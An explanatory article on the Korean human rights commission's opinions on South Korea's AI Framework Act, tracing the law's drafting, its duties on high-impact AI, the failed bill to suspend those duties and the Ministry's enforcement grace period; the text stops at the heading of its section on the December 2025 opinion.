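# The National Human Rights Commission of Korea's opinions on South Korea's AI Framework Act

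## The Commission, its powers and the making of the AI Framework Act

The National Human Rights Commission of Korea (the Commission) is an independent state body that investigates human rights violations and advises public authorities on law and policy. Between 2023 and 2025 it gave three formal opinions on South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence (AI), the AI Framework Act, also known as the AI Basic Act (the Act). In August 2023 it commented on a bill that never passed. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. In September 2025 the Commission opposed a proposal to suspend the duties in the Act, and in December 2025 it asked for changes to the draft Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that fills in the details the Act leaves open. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

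### Opinions and recommendations

The Commission dates from 25 November 2001, according to its *Annual Report 2016*. Its founding statute, the *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act* (2020), guarantees its independence and provides for eleven commissioners. The President of the Republic appoints all eleven, of whom the President chooses four, the National Assembly selects four, and the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court nominates three. Commissioners serve three-year terms, renewable once, and may not belong to a political party. They can be removed against their will only if they are sentenced to prison or suffer lasting incapacity.

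Article 19 of that statute allows the Commission to study laws, policies and practices that affect human rights and to present "recommendations or opinions" on what needs improving. The article expressly covers bills before the National Assembly, so the Commission could comment on an AI bill while lawmakers were still working on it. Ministries must also notify the Commission in advance when they plan legislation likely to affect human rights. Neither lawmakers nor ministers have to follow its advice.

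Under Article 25, the head of an agency who receives a recommendation from the Commission must "respect and endeavor to implement" it and must send the Commission an implementation plan within 90 days. An agency head who does not carry out the recommendation must give reasons. Article 25 attaches none of these duties to an opinion, so a minister may lawfully leave one unanswered. The Commission can publish both recommendations and opinions, and publicity is its main means of pressure when it issues an opinion.

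All three statements on the Act were opinions. English-language writing tends to blur the distinction between opinions and recommendations. Sangchul Park (2026), for example, calls all three "recommendations" in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a law review article on the Act. The distinction matters in judging the response, because a recipient who did not reply to an opinion broke no rule.

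The Commission has also come to issue opinions more often than policy recommendations. By the end of 2016, it had issued 303 recommendations and 318 opinions. Its *Annual Report 2022* gives totals of 472 and 697. If the two reports' totals were counted the same way, the Commission issued 169 recommendations and more than twice as many opinions (379) in those six years.

### What the Commission had already said about AI

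The Commission commented on AI legislation as early as 2020. In November 2019, Kim Kyung-jin, then an independent member of the National Assembly, had introduced a bill to promote the AI industry by having the government draw up basic plans and support the sector. The Commission's standing committee, made up of the chair and the full-time commissioners, asked the Assembly to include respect for human dignity and prevention of discrimination by AI as general human rights principles in any such law.

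Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the Commission's reasons drew heavily on foreign cases. Amazon had developed a system that unfairly marked women down when screening job applicants. A tool that informed sentencing in the United States had rated Black defendants up to 77 per cent more likely than others to commit future violent crimes. The Commission also cited press reports that 96 per cent of deepfake videos worldwide were pornographic and that Korean female celebrities made up a quarter of the victims. It was also worried about opacity, arguing that the reasons behind a judgment matter once it affects somebody's life or rights, even though it hardly matters that nobody can follow the reasoning of a program that plays Go.

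The opinion had no effect on Kim's bill, which lapsed when the 20th National Assembly's term ended in May 2020. The Commission had requested little more than principles.

Two years later the Commission was asking for much more, partly because of a chatbot. In December 2020 the Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman student. It went offline within weeks, after making racist and discriminatory remarks. Its training data also included private chat messages whose senders had not consented (Lee 2025, *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*). The Institute for Digital Rights, a civil society group, complained to the Commission. In an interview with Kim in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The Rights of 'Affected Persons'"), the Institute's director, Chang Yeo-kyung, recalls that the Commission dismissed the complaint because Iruda was not human. Chang compares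 this to a consumer agency saying it cannot help with a defective product because the product is not a person.

Chang says the Institute then kept pressing the Commission to take a position on AI, and that the Commission ordered research and produced guidelines. The Institute also suggested that the Commission apply its experience with human rights impact assessments of public institutions to AI. Such an assessment is a structured check, before and during a system's use, of how the system may harm people's rights and how to prevent it. Chang has a stake in this account, and the Commission was already thinking about AI before Iruda existed. Still, the account fits the record in one respect, since impact assessment does not appear in Park Cheol-eung's report of the 2020 opinion but is prominent in the guidelines.

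The Commission announced its "Human Rights Guidelines on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" on 17 May 2022. Cho, in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*, lists their main headings:

- human dignity, individual autonomy and diversity
- transparency and a duty to explain
- the right to self-determination
- a ban on discrimination
- human rights impact assessments for AI
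- a grading of AI by risk, with laws to match

The Commission explained that people affected by AI had no opportunity to express a view or take part in decisions about introducing and running it. It addressed the guidelines to the Prime Minister, the Minister of Science and ICT, and the heads of the commissions responsible for personal information, communications, fair trade and financial services. It wanted these bodies to supervise private companies as well as public institutions. It also asked the Prime Minister to coordinate the ministries and see to the necessary legislation.

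Unlike the 2020 statement, the guidelines were a recommendation, so the recipient had to reply within 90 days. The minister whose staff were preparing an AI law thus had a formal request for impact assessment and risk grading nine months before an Assembly subcommittee approved a bill.

### Six years to a law

The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Ministry) did much of the early drafting. It gave the task to a subordinate agency, the National Information Society Agency, and convened a task force of lawyers, scholars and other experts four times between 2020 and 2023. Members of the Assembly then introduced the bills. This is common practice in Korea, Park notes, because a bill that a ministry submits in its own name must first go through public notice and a regulatory impact assessment. Park's article and CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment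 of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act from a research centre at Georgetown University, between them supply most of the dates:

- **December 2019:** The government's National AI Strategy puts a framework law on the official agenda.
- **1 July 2021:** Jeong Pil-mo and 22 other members of the 21st National Assembly introduce a bill to promote AI and create "a foundation for trust".
- **14 February 2023:** A subcommittee of the Assembly's science and ICT committee approves a merged bill.
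- **29 May 2024:** The Assembly's term ends and the merged bill lapses.
- **26 November 2024:** In the new Assembly, the committee merges nineteen fresh bills into one.
- **26 December 2024:** The plenary passes the Act.
- **21 January 2025:** The Act becomes Law No. 20676.
- **22 January 2026:** The Act enters into force.

The 2023 bill contained the principle "permit first, regulate later", under which AI is lawful by default and restricted only afterwards. The 2019 strategy had already made this principle the basic direction for regulating AI. Park attributes the bill's failure to resistance from civil society groups and the Commission's objections.

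*Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by two digital rights organisations, cites the 2023 subcommittee's minutes and complains that it hardly debated the main issues. The bill the subcommittee approved then stalled for more than a year, whereas the 2024 bill went from the committee to a plenary vote in a month. The parties agreed on the 2024 bill despite a constitutional crisis, in which President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December and the Assembly impeached him. They presented the bill as legislation for people's livelihoods. When it reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, the chair proposed passing it first and fixing any unfinished parts by amendment later.

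### Who wanted what

Park attributes the Ministry's role largely to institutional ambition. AI policy had gone to the part of the Ministry that descends from the old telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its reach from carriers to internet services. A "horizontal" law, one that applies the same rules across all industries, would give the Ministry authority over a technology that other agencies also wanted to regulate. The Ministry's chief concern was speed, and it combined industrial support and regulation in a single law so that supporters of each would get something. Officials have informally suggested that the support measures were the real aim and that the duties were included to win votes from progressive lawmakers.

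The science and ICT committee worked closely with the Ministry. The committee also oversees broadcasting, a far more partisan subject in Korea, and this has shaped its membership. When the current Assembly formed the committee in 2024, eleven of its twenty members were former journalists and three had a background in science or technology.

Four civil society groups led the campaign for stricter rules: the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They wanted a law closer to the European Union's AI Act, with outright bans on some uses of AI. The large Korean platforms, including Naver and Kakao, liked the support measures but disliked the duties, while start-ups complained that they were unprepared for the cost of compliance. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft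 and OpenAI, asked for clearer definitions of "user" and "high-risk AI" as early as August 2021.

Park places the Commission close to the civil society camp and writes that it "largely echoed" the activists. Chang's recollections partly support this. But Park was also involved in the policy process, advising the Ministry in 2021 against copying the European model and later working with the presidential AI council on amending the Act. Ministry grants funded the research, though the article criticizes the Ministry. In places the article treats the Commission's positions as borrowed, but the Commission's 2020 opinion came before the earliest activist statement on the law that the article lists.

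### What the Act requires

Much of the Act is about promoting industry through research support, training data, data centres and help for small firms. Its duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning those who develop AI or offer products or services that use it. The main duties are in Articles 31 to 35.

| Article | Duty of the AI business operator |
|---|---|
| 31 | Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI. Label generative output, and clearly flag realistic synthetic sound, images and video. |
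| 32 | For systems above a set amount of training computation, identify, assess and reduce risks over the whole life cycle, monitor safety accidents and report to the Ministry. |
| 33 | Check in advance whether the AI is high-impact, and ask the Ministry to confirm if necessary. |
| 34 | For high-impact AI, run a risk management plan, explain results and the main criteria behind them as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign human oversight and keep records. |
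| 35 | For high-impact AI, "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand. |

Most of this turns on the term "high-impact AI", which replaced "high-risk AI" during the 2024 merger. A system must meet two conditions to qualify. It must be capable of significantly affecting human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and its use must fall within an area on the Act's list. Park sorts the ten named areas into two groups. Five chiefly concern safety: energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear materials and facilities, and transport. The other five chiefly concern rights:

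- the provision of health care
- the analysis of biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints, for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights or obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, for example on eligibility for a service or on charges
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

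An eleventh item allows the government to add more areas by presidential decree. The Act bans no use of AI outright, and it exempts AI for defence and national security. Chang and colleagues criticise it for both, among other things.

They also object that the Act does little for affected persons, meaning people whose lives or rights are affected by an AI system they did not choose or buy. Articles 31 and 34 protect "users", the people or organisations that receive an AI product or service. When a company buys software to rank job applicants, the company can be the user, while the applicant, who has more to lose, is an affected person. Park finds that, of the duties in the table, only the impact assessment in Article 35 protects people in the applicant's position.

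The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. Lee lists four grounds for a fine of that size. Three concern companies: failing to give users the required notice, failing to appoint a domestic agent where a foreign company needs one, and disobeying an order under the Act. The fourth is the leaking of sensitive information by members of the national AI committee, though the article list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has a separate article for penalties other than administrative fines. On Lee's reading, a company that has no risk management plan for its high-impact AI can be fined only if it disobeys a Ministry order to make one. The Ministry has announced a one-year grace period for fines, during which it will investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses.

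## The 2023 opinion: delete "permit first, regulate later" and require impact assessment

In August 2023, six months after the subcommittee approved the merged AI bill, the Commission asked the Speaker of the National Assembly for changes to it. The Commission objected mainly to a clause that wrote "permit first, regulate later" into law, and it wanted the bill to provide for human rights impact assessments.

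### The merged bill

Sangchul Park calls the clause declaratory, meaning it stated a principle but imposed no duty. Such a clause matters mostly for how officials apply the rest of a law. An official drafting detailed rules, or deciding whether a restriction covers a doubtful case, could cite it as a reason to leave a product on the market.

The rest of the bill did little to offset it. Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, complained in an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that the bill did not require providers to control AI's risks, set no penalties and offered no remedies to people harmed by AI.

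On the first point, Oh may have been too severe. Chang and colleagues, a group that includes Oh, write that a bill the government backed in 2024 differed little from the 2023 bill, except that it left out the clause. The 2024 bill listed duties for operators of high-risk AI, close to those now in Article 34 of the Act. *Civil Society Opinion on the AI Bills* (2024), by four civil society groups, points out that the bill had no penalty for neglecting these duties. If the 2023 bill had much the same list, it gave operators duties but set no fine for neglecting them.

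Lawmakers had seen stricter drafts than the merged bill of 2023, which was closer to the lighter ones. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) compares two bills from 2021. Nearly three-quarters of the bill introduced in July was about developing and using AI. It required developers only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy, with no sanction if they failed. The November bill placed specific duties on developers and operators, added special requirements for high-risk AI, gave users rights, and included relief for damage among its basic principles. A 2022 bill kept the category of high-risk AI but reduced operators' duties to notification.

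### The argument over regulating later

The clause put into statute what had been government policy for years. Korean policymakers feared that rules made in advance would stifle innovation or accidentally pick winners. According to Park and colleagues, Korea also voiced doubts in international forums about placing strict obligations on industry to prevent risks that some considered ill-defined. The government's 2020 AI ethics standards were not binding and aimed at "a self-regulatory environment". The scandal over the chatbot Iruda made officials talk more about trustworthy AI, but they still preferred self-regulation.

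According to Oh, companies, sympathetic experts and the conservative press argued that Europe was regulating AI because it had fallen behind. They said Korea had no reason to rush regulation because Naver and Kakao were building their own large models.

Supporters of the clause could also point out that acting afterwards sometimes worked, with regulators using existing laws that applied to AI. The privacy regulator fined Iruda's developer in April 2021. The Fair Trade Commission fined Naver in 2020 for manipulating its shopping search in favour of its own products, and in February 2023, the month of the subcommittee vote, it fined Kakao for favouring its own taxis in a dispatch algorithm.

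But those were privacy and competition cases. Oh objected that no Korean law required anyone to check training data for bias before launch, or to keep the records an investigator would need to trace a fault. Regulating later depends on having such records and on knowing which systems are in use. Nobody knew which AI systems the public sector was using. Public institutions had no duty to report or register them, so researchers at the Software Policy & Research Institute had to work from procurement data. Chang and colleagues cite the researchers' count of 3,870 AI contracts between 2013 and 2022, including 922 in 2022.

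I think the four groups' best argument against waiting is one they made when criticizing the lack of bans in the 2024 bills.

A company will fight a ban on a system it has already built, so a government does not help industry by letting firms develop what it may later forbid. The Ministry responded to calls for stricter rules by saying that AI was still at an early stage and regulation should stay minimal. The groups answered with two events from late 2023. KB Kookmin Bank dismissed 240 call-centre workers at once after introducing an AI service, and an industrial robot crushed a worker to death after mistaking him for a box. The robot death is a much stronger example, because it is hard to see which provision in any of the drafts would have saved the bank workers' jobs.

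### What the Commission asked for

Chang and colleagues date the Commission's opinion to 21 August 2023, and the Commission announced it on 24 August. The title of its press release contained the two main requests, to remove the "permit first, regulate later" principle and to introduce a human rights impact assessment. Chang and colleagues describe the second request more broadly, as a call for provisions to prevent and regulate human rights violations and discrimination, including impact assessment.

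According to the four groups' opinion of October 2024, the Commission had also called for assessments to be compulsory, at least for businesses that use high-risk AI, and for a law that spelled out the rights of users and of people whose data AI systems process, with a procedure for redress when AI causes harm. The groups do not specify where the Commission said this. It could be the 2023 opinion or the 2022 guidelines, which already covered impact assessment, transparency and a duty to explain. These demands are therefore best read as the Commission's general position at the time.

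The Commission's two main requests support each other, because an assessment before launch is useful only if the launch can be delayed until the result is known. If lawmakers had added an assessment but kept the "permit first, regulate later" clause, an operator that found a serious risk could have cited the clause to justify launching anyway. The Commission had also complained in 2022 that people affected by AI had no say in decisions to introduce it. Under the clause, they would typically be heard only after the harm had occurred.

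### How an impact assessment works

A technical test checks whether a system does what its makers intended. A human rights impact assessment examines how the system affects people, and a system that passes a technical test can still fail this assessment.

Chang and colleagues describe a welfare case from Serbia that shows the difference. A woman received donations of 20,000 dinars, about 170 euros, towards her daughter's funeral. The automated system registered the payment correctly but had no means of recognising what it was for, so it counted the money as regular income and she lost her benefits. People in her position could not get an explanation from social workers and had to go from office to office to appeal.

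Before launch, an assessor would first list who depends on such a system's decisions and what they could lose, which here is the money they live on. The assessor would then trace how the system could harm them, for example by treating every payment as income or by penalising people for being poor. In another welfare system that Chang and colleagues discuss, low income, unemployment and living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood all raised a person's risk score. Next, the assessor would check the safeguards: whether a member of staff has the time and authority to overrule the system, whether claimants learn that a machine was involved, and where they can appeal. The agency would fix what it could or decide not to use the system. If it went ahead, it would reassess the system once real cases came in.

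The Commission released an AI human rights impact assessment tool in May 2024, nine months after the opinion. According to APC, Jinbonet activists took part in the research behind it, as they had for the 2022 guidelines. The tool was therefore available to the Ministry while the Assembly was working on the Act, but Chang and colleagues complain that the Ministry ignored it.

Who carries out the assessment matters as much as the questions. An operator knows its system best but has an interest in finding few problems. In the January 2026 interview with Kim, Chang Yeo-kyung argues that an assessment can be effective only if affected people take part democratically. Chang also wants the Commission involved so that a ministry focused on industry does not run the process alone.

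### How the clause disappeared

Sangchul Park counts the Commission's objection among the reasons the bill failed. Park writes that the next Assembly removed the clause during its review, and cites the Assembly's review report of August 2024. Chang and colleagues, however, write that the Assembly "completely ignored" the Commission's opinion, and that the Ministry removed the clause towards the end of the 21st Assembly in response to civil society.

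Judging by the dates, the dispute began with civic groups rather than the Commission. The groups held a press conference against the bill on 9 March 2023, less than a month after the subcommittee vote. On 26 April the Ministry responded in writing to an opinion paper they had submitted to the Assembly, and they then filed a rebuttal. The Commission issued its opinion after these exchanges. The bill had been stuck for six months by then, so the Commission cannot have caused the delay, though it may have prolonged it.

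The Ministry's statements also suggest that the campaigners changed its mind. It claimed to have revised the bill to reflect civil society's views, though Chang and colleagues report that in closed meetings with companies it said it had "minimally incorporated" them. Because the clause was declaratory, the Ministry could drop it without adding any duties for business. It then pressed for the bill's passage, citing the AI summit in Seoul, but the bill lapsed.

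The two accounts of the deletion can both be right. The new Assembly's main government-backed bill, which Jung Jeom-sik introduced and every member of the People Power Party signed, left the clause out. Two other bills, from Kim Sung-won and Kim Woo-young, still contained it in October 2024, and the four groups objected that the previous Assembly had already deleted it. So in 2024 the committee had to choose whether to bring back a clause the Ministry had abandoned.

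Both sources have an interest in this question. Chang and colleagues belong to the organisations that ran the campaign, while Park treats the Commission as repeating the activists' position. On the evidence they give, the Commission was a secondary cause, lending the authority of a state body to a demand that others had been making for months. There is less evidence that it changed wider government policy. On 25 September 2023, a month after the announcement, the Ministry presented a "Digital Bill of Rights" to the cabinet, and DataGuidance still described the government as preferring self-regulation for the AI industry.

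The Commission seems to have been absent from the most important debate, which was over the 2024 bills. Park lists its opinions on the law, and none concerns those bills. The science and ICT committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024 and merged nineteen bills in only two subcommittee meetings. During those months, the Commission's latest formal opinion on the legislation was about a bill that no longer existed. Ministries must notify the Commission of legislation they plan, but that duty may never have applied because members of the Assembly had introduced these bills. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, from June 2026, states that nobody consulted the Commission and that the process did not reflect its views at all. The second claim goes too far, given what happened to the "permit first, regulate later" clause.

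### The requests and the Act

The table compares the Commission's requests with the Act as the Assembly passed it in December 2024. The four groups attribute the last request to the Commission without citing a document.

| Request | The Act as passed |
|---|---|
| Delete "permit first, regulate later" | The Act does not contain the clause. |
| Introduce human rights impact assessments | Article 35 tells operators of high-impact AI to "endeavor" to assess effects on fundamental rights beforehand. |
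| Add provisions against rights violations and discrimination | Articles 31 to 34 place duties on operators. Under Article 40 the Ministry can investigate and order corrections. |
| Spell out people's rights and a procedure for redress | Article 3 includes a principle that affected persons should receive an explanation. They can file reports and complaints, but the Act sets up no procedure for redress. |

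The Commission got a provision on impact assessment, but not the obligation it wanted. The wording resembles a bill from Lee Hoon-ki, which the four groups welcomed in October 2024 for including an assessment. They regretted that it required operators only to make an effort and left the content and method to a presidential decree. Four weeks later the committee approved a text with the same weakness. An operator that makes no assessment can say that it tried, and it would be difficult for the Ministry to prove otherwise. Article 35 does create one incentive, because state bodies choosing high-impact AI products must give priority consideration to those whose operators have carried out an assessment. That could matter to companies that sell to government, but a private employer buying recruitment software has no such reason to ask for an assessment.

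The Act's lack of bans was mostly a defeat for civil society, since neither of the Commission's two main requests was for a ban. The government argued that only the European Union had prohibited particular AI systems and that bans could hold back industry. Of the eleven bills pending in October 2024, only Kwon Chil-seung's had a provision on prohibited AI, and it left the government to decide by decree what to prohibit.

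Affected persons gained some recognition late in the process. Chang and colleagues' list of improvements includes the Act's definition of affected persons and Article 3's provision for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the reasons behind an AI decision. Affected persons are due an explanation only where AI significantly affects life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and only as far as is technically and reasonably feasible. Their protection is weaker when it comes to notice, which operators owe to users. The four groups give the example of a suspect who may never find out that the police profiled them with AI. Of the eleven bills, only Hwang Hee's included rights to an explanation, to object or refuse, and to request documents, but it gave those rights to "users".

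Outside the AI Framework Act, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act offers some protection. People can refuse a decision that a fully automated system makes by processing their data, or demand an explanation of it, if the decision significantly affects their rights or duties. A rejected job applicant could use this provision, though perhaps not if a manager had approved the software's ranking.

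The other half of the Commission's broader request concerned discrimination, but only three of the eleven bills made non-discrimination a basic principle. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections* (2026) records a later bill, of 20 July 2026, that would add a non-discrimination requirement to the Act.

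## The September 2025 opinion against suspending the Act's duties for three years

On 17 April 2025, less than four months after the Assembly passed the Act, a group of lawmakers proposed a bill to postpone the Act's main duties on companies until January 2029. The Commission objected on 1 September. The bill did not advance and the duties began on schedule, but the Ministry then suspended nearly all enforcement for at least a year.

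### The Hwang bill

The lead sponsor, Hwang Jung-a, belonged to the Democratic Party, which was already the largest party in the Assembly and became the ruling party when Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election in June 2025. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a Korean law firm's note on the Act's passage, lists a bill by Hwang among the nineteen that the committee merged into the Act.

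Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Basic Act on Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* lists the amendment as Bill No. 2209896. The bill would have delayed Articles 31 to 35 for three years, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). Those five articles contain the main duties on AI business operators, from labelling to impact assessment.

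Everything outside the suspended block would have started in January 2026, including the support for industry and the regulatory articles on domestic agents (36), investigations (40) and fines (43). These three articles would have had little to apply to during the suspension. A foreign company's domestic agent, for instance, submits the safety results that Article 32 requires, asks the Ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact under Article 33, and supports compliance with Article 34. Under Hwang's bill, large foreign firms would have had to appoint an agent three years before these tasks began.

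### The case for delay

Hwang argued that premature regulation could make Korea miss a "golden opportunity" to become an AI power while global competition was intensifying. Industry had made a similar case two months earlier. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports a call for a grace period of two to three years at a National Assembly hearing in February, where the chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association appeared.

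The practical complaints were stronger than the slogan. A company had to work out in advance whether its product was high-impact AI, and the Act left much of the detail to an Enforcement Decree that did not yet exist. In April 2025 the Ministry promised the decree by the end of June, but it did not publish a first draft until 8 September. The formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December, ending one month before the duties began. The rules were still incomplete in August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance commented on a draft of the Ministry's notice on how to carry out the safety duties in Article 32. It asked the Ministry to hold the notice back until work on revising the Act was finished.

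Small firms had most to fear from this uncertainty. Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act applies to them as it does to large firms, though they rarely have compliance staff. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98 per cent of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The survey came from Startup Alliance, which has an interest in the result, and firms that feel unready may still be able to comply. Besides fines, the industry feared that a single investigation could cripple a young company, whatever the outcome, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

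Many companies also had other regulators to satisfy. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) advises clients to check the laws on finance, medicine, telecommunications and distribution as well as the Act. In the firm's example, a company that uses AI to alter content its users upload must work out how to fit the Act's label and the privacy law's notice on one screen if the content includes personal information.

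Jeon (2025), in *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a report for a free-market think tank, pointed to developments abroad: the Trump administration's repeal of its predecessor's executive order on AI, European governments that were turning from regulation to industrial support, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had intensified competition between China and the United States. By December the European Union was planning to ease its own rules. Financial News' *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), an editorial, warned that Korea would be the first to implement such a law, even though the EU had passed one earlier.

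These points make a good case for some delay, but not much of one for three years. Companies needed the final rules and some months to prepare, and a shorter postponement counted from the date of the decree would have given them both. Overlap with other laws would have been just as much of a problem in 2029, and the September draft addressed it by accepting compliance with a similar duty under another law as compliance with the Act. The bill also treated start-ups the same as large companies such as Naver.

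Some critics of the duties wanted to fix them. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the Act burdened firms with "process-heavy reporting" when it should have judged how their systems performed. The paper called for targeted changes to the Act and the decree before the defects became permanent. A suspension would have left time for such changes but not made them, and the Ministry would have learned little about which duties worked while none were in force.

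### The Commission's opinion

The Commission addressed its opinion to the Speaker of the National Assembly. The Korean title, 인공지능 기본법 규제 조항 시행 유예는 신중하게 검토해야, means roughly "Suspension of the AI Framework Act's regulatory provisions needs careful review". Korean officials often ask for "careful review" to object politely. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) interpreted the opinion as support for the duties.

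The Commission's main reason was that the provisions were necessary to secure transparency, safety and reliability from an AI system's planning through its development and operation. Recruitment software shows why the timing matters. At the planning stage, someone decides what the software should look for, perhaps a resemblance to people the company has hired before. Engineers then train it on the records of those hires. If the company has favoured men, the software is biased before any applicant uses it. Removing the bias at that point may require new data and a new model, when customers already depend on the old one.

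The suspended articles apply at several of these points. Articles 33 and 35 call for checks before a high-impact product reaches the market, Article 32 covers the whole life of the largest models, and Article 34 requires human oversight and records while a high-impact system is in use. Under Hwang's bill, a company could have planned, built and sold a system between 2026 and 2028 without any of these duties. In 2029 it would have had to change the finished product to comply, and it would have had good reason to lobby for another extension.

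In effect, the bill would have brought back the principle of "permit first, regulate later" for three years. The Commission had opposed that principle in 2023, so its position was consistent, but the provisions it was now defending fell well short of what it had asked for. A suspension would have removed even the weak provision on impact assessment and the advantage in state purchasing that goes with it.

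The Commission's reasoning does not resolve the complaint about unfinished rules, since a company planning a product in September 2025 could not follow a decree that the Ministry had not finished drafting. But the Act itself gave the company enough notice to record where its training data came from and to put someone in charge of checking the system's decisions.

### How the bill failed

The government had been considering another way to help companies since at least June. The Ministry told the new president's planning team that it might suspend fines for some time and draft the decree to give heavy priority to AI development. Yoo (2025), who saw the Ministry's report, writes in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* that the Ministry described the effect of suspending fines as similar to delaying the fine provision itself. In July the Ministry said publicly that it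 had not decided on any suspension.

The science and ICT committee did not support Hwang's bill. The Assembly amended the Act at the end of December 2025 to reorganise the presidential AI committee, prepare for artificial general intelligence, and support public-sector adoption and vulnerable groups. Yoo (2025) reports that the amendment left the disputed rules and penalties unchanged. The duties took effect with the rest of the Act on 22 January 2026 (Jie, 2026).

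The Commission therefore got the result it wanted from the Assembly, but it probably did little to cause it. The Ministry had described its alternative to the planning team more than two months before the Commission announced its opinion. Once the Ministry could spare companies the penalties on its own, the ruling party had less reason to pass a bill openly suspending part of a law it had just voted for, though the opinion may have made such a vote more embarrassing.

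The opinion could have less effect on the Ministry's plan to enforce the Act leniently, because the Commission had written to the Speaker about a bill, and the Ministry's plan didn't need a vote in the Assembly.

### From a pause on fines to a pause on investigations

The Ministry presented its plan on 8 September, a week after the Commission's announcement. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* describes a guidance period of unspecified length, during which officials would respond to violations with corrective orders and advice before imposing fines. In November the Ministry set the minimum length at one year, according to its release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*.

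By the time the Act took effect, the pause had expanded to cover investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, according to Shin & Kim. The Ministry will investigate only in highly exceptional cases, where a serious social problem such as a fatal accident or human rights violation has occurred.

Pausing corrective orders as well as fines matters because, for most of the duties in Articles 31 to 35, the Ministry can fine a company only after it has disobeyed such an order. If only fines had been paused, the Ministry could still have issued those orders. With investigations and orders also paused, the Ministry will normally take no action against a company that ignores its high-impact duties.

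### How much of the suspension came back

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Min quotes official documents that describe the Ministry's aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min concludes that the Act is largely an empty shell and that people will have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Act, which has an active regulator. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that civil society groups also objected to the delay in penalties.

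| | Hwang's bill | The Ministry's grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 31 to 35 | No legal force until January 2029 | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Investigations and corrective orders | Nothing to enforce under these articles | Only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations |
| Fines | None under these articles | On hold |
| Length | Three years, set by statute | At least one year, set by the Ministry |

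For enforcement, the grace period therefore has most of the same effect as the first year of Hwang's suspension. Its exceptions do little to address the Commission's argument about timing, because they apply after someone has died or had their rights violated. By then, a regulator cannot influence how the company planned the system.

Min goes too far, though, in treating the duties as empty. A company that breaks them still breaks the law, and its customers, investors and insurers may care about that even if the Ministry does not act. Operators of high-impact AI must publish the main points of their risk management and explanation plans, and keep documents showing their safety measures for five years. If a system rejects loan applicants unfairly in 2026 and the harm comes to light in 2028, an investigator can ask for those documents. Under Hwang's bill, the company would not have needed to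 create them. Lee also notes that the maximum fine would mean little to most medium-sized or large companies, so suspending it removes less deterrence than the word "moratorium" suggests.

Some evidence suggests that companies have not simply waited. Cho Byeo-ri (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the Ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency duties in Article 31. Enquiries don't prove compliance, but a company that expected to ignore the law would be unlikely to ask how to follow it. The same report describes continuing confusion over labelling and over what counts as high-impact AI. This confusion can support either side, since the rules were still unclear after eight months of operation, but the Ministry learned from the enquiries where they were unclear.

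### Whether the pause will end in 2027

The grace period can end no earlier than 22 January 2027, because the Ministry promised "at least" a year. The Ministry does not appear to have announced an end date or an extension. In July 2026, Lee treated an extension as possible and argued against it. Lee proposed that the government phase in enforcement and raise the penalties, so that companies know which duties will be enforced and when.

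The Assembly has meanwhile moved on from whether the duties should start to what they should contain. Members introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn's (2026) *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. None of the bills it describes would suspend the duties. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling rule. Another would extend high-impact AI to systems that assign work to employees or manage them. Park Dong-hae's (2026) *사내용 AI까지 규제?* reports that the Federation of Korean Industries proposed nineteen changes in October and complained that AI which companies use only internally faces the same rules as services for customers. The Ministry could use the pending amendments to justify prolonging the pause, by arguing that companies should not have to prepare for rules that are about to change. Supporters of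 Hwang's bill made much the same argument about the unfinished decree.

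## The December 2025 opinion on the Enforcement Decree and what the government adopted

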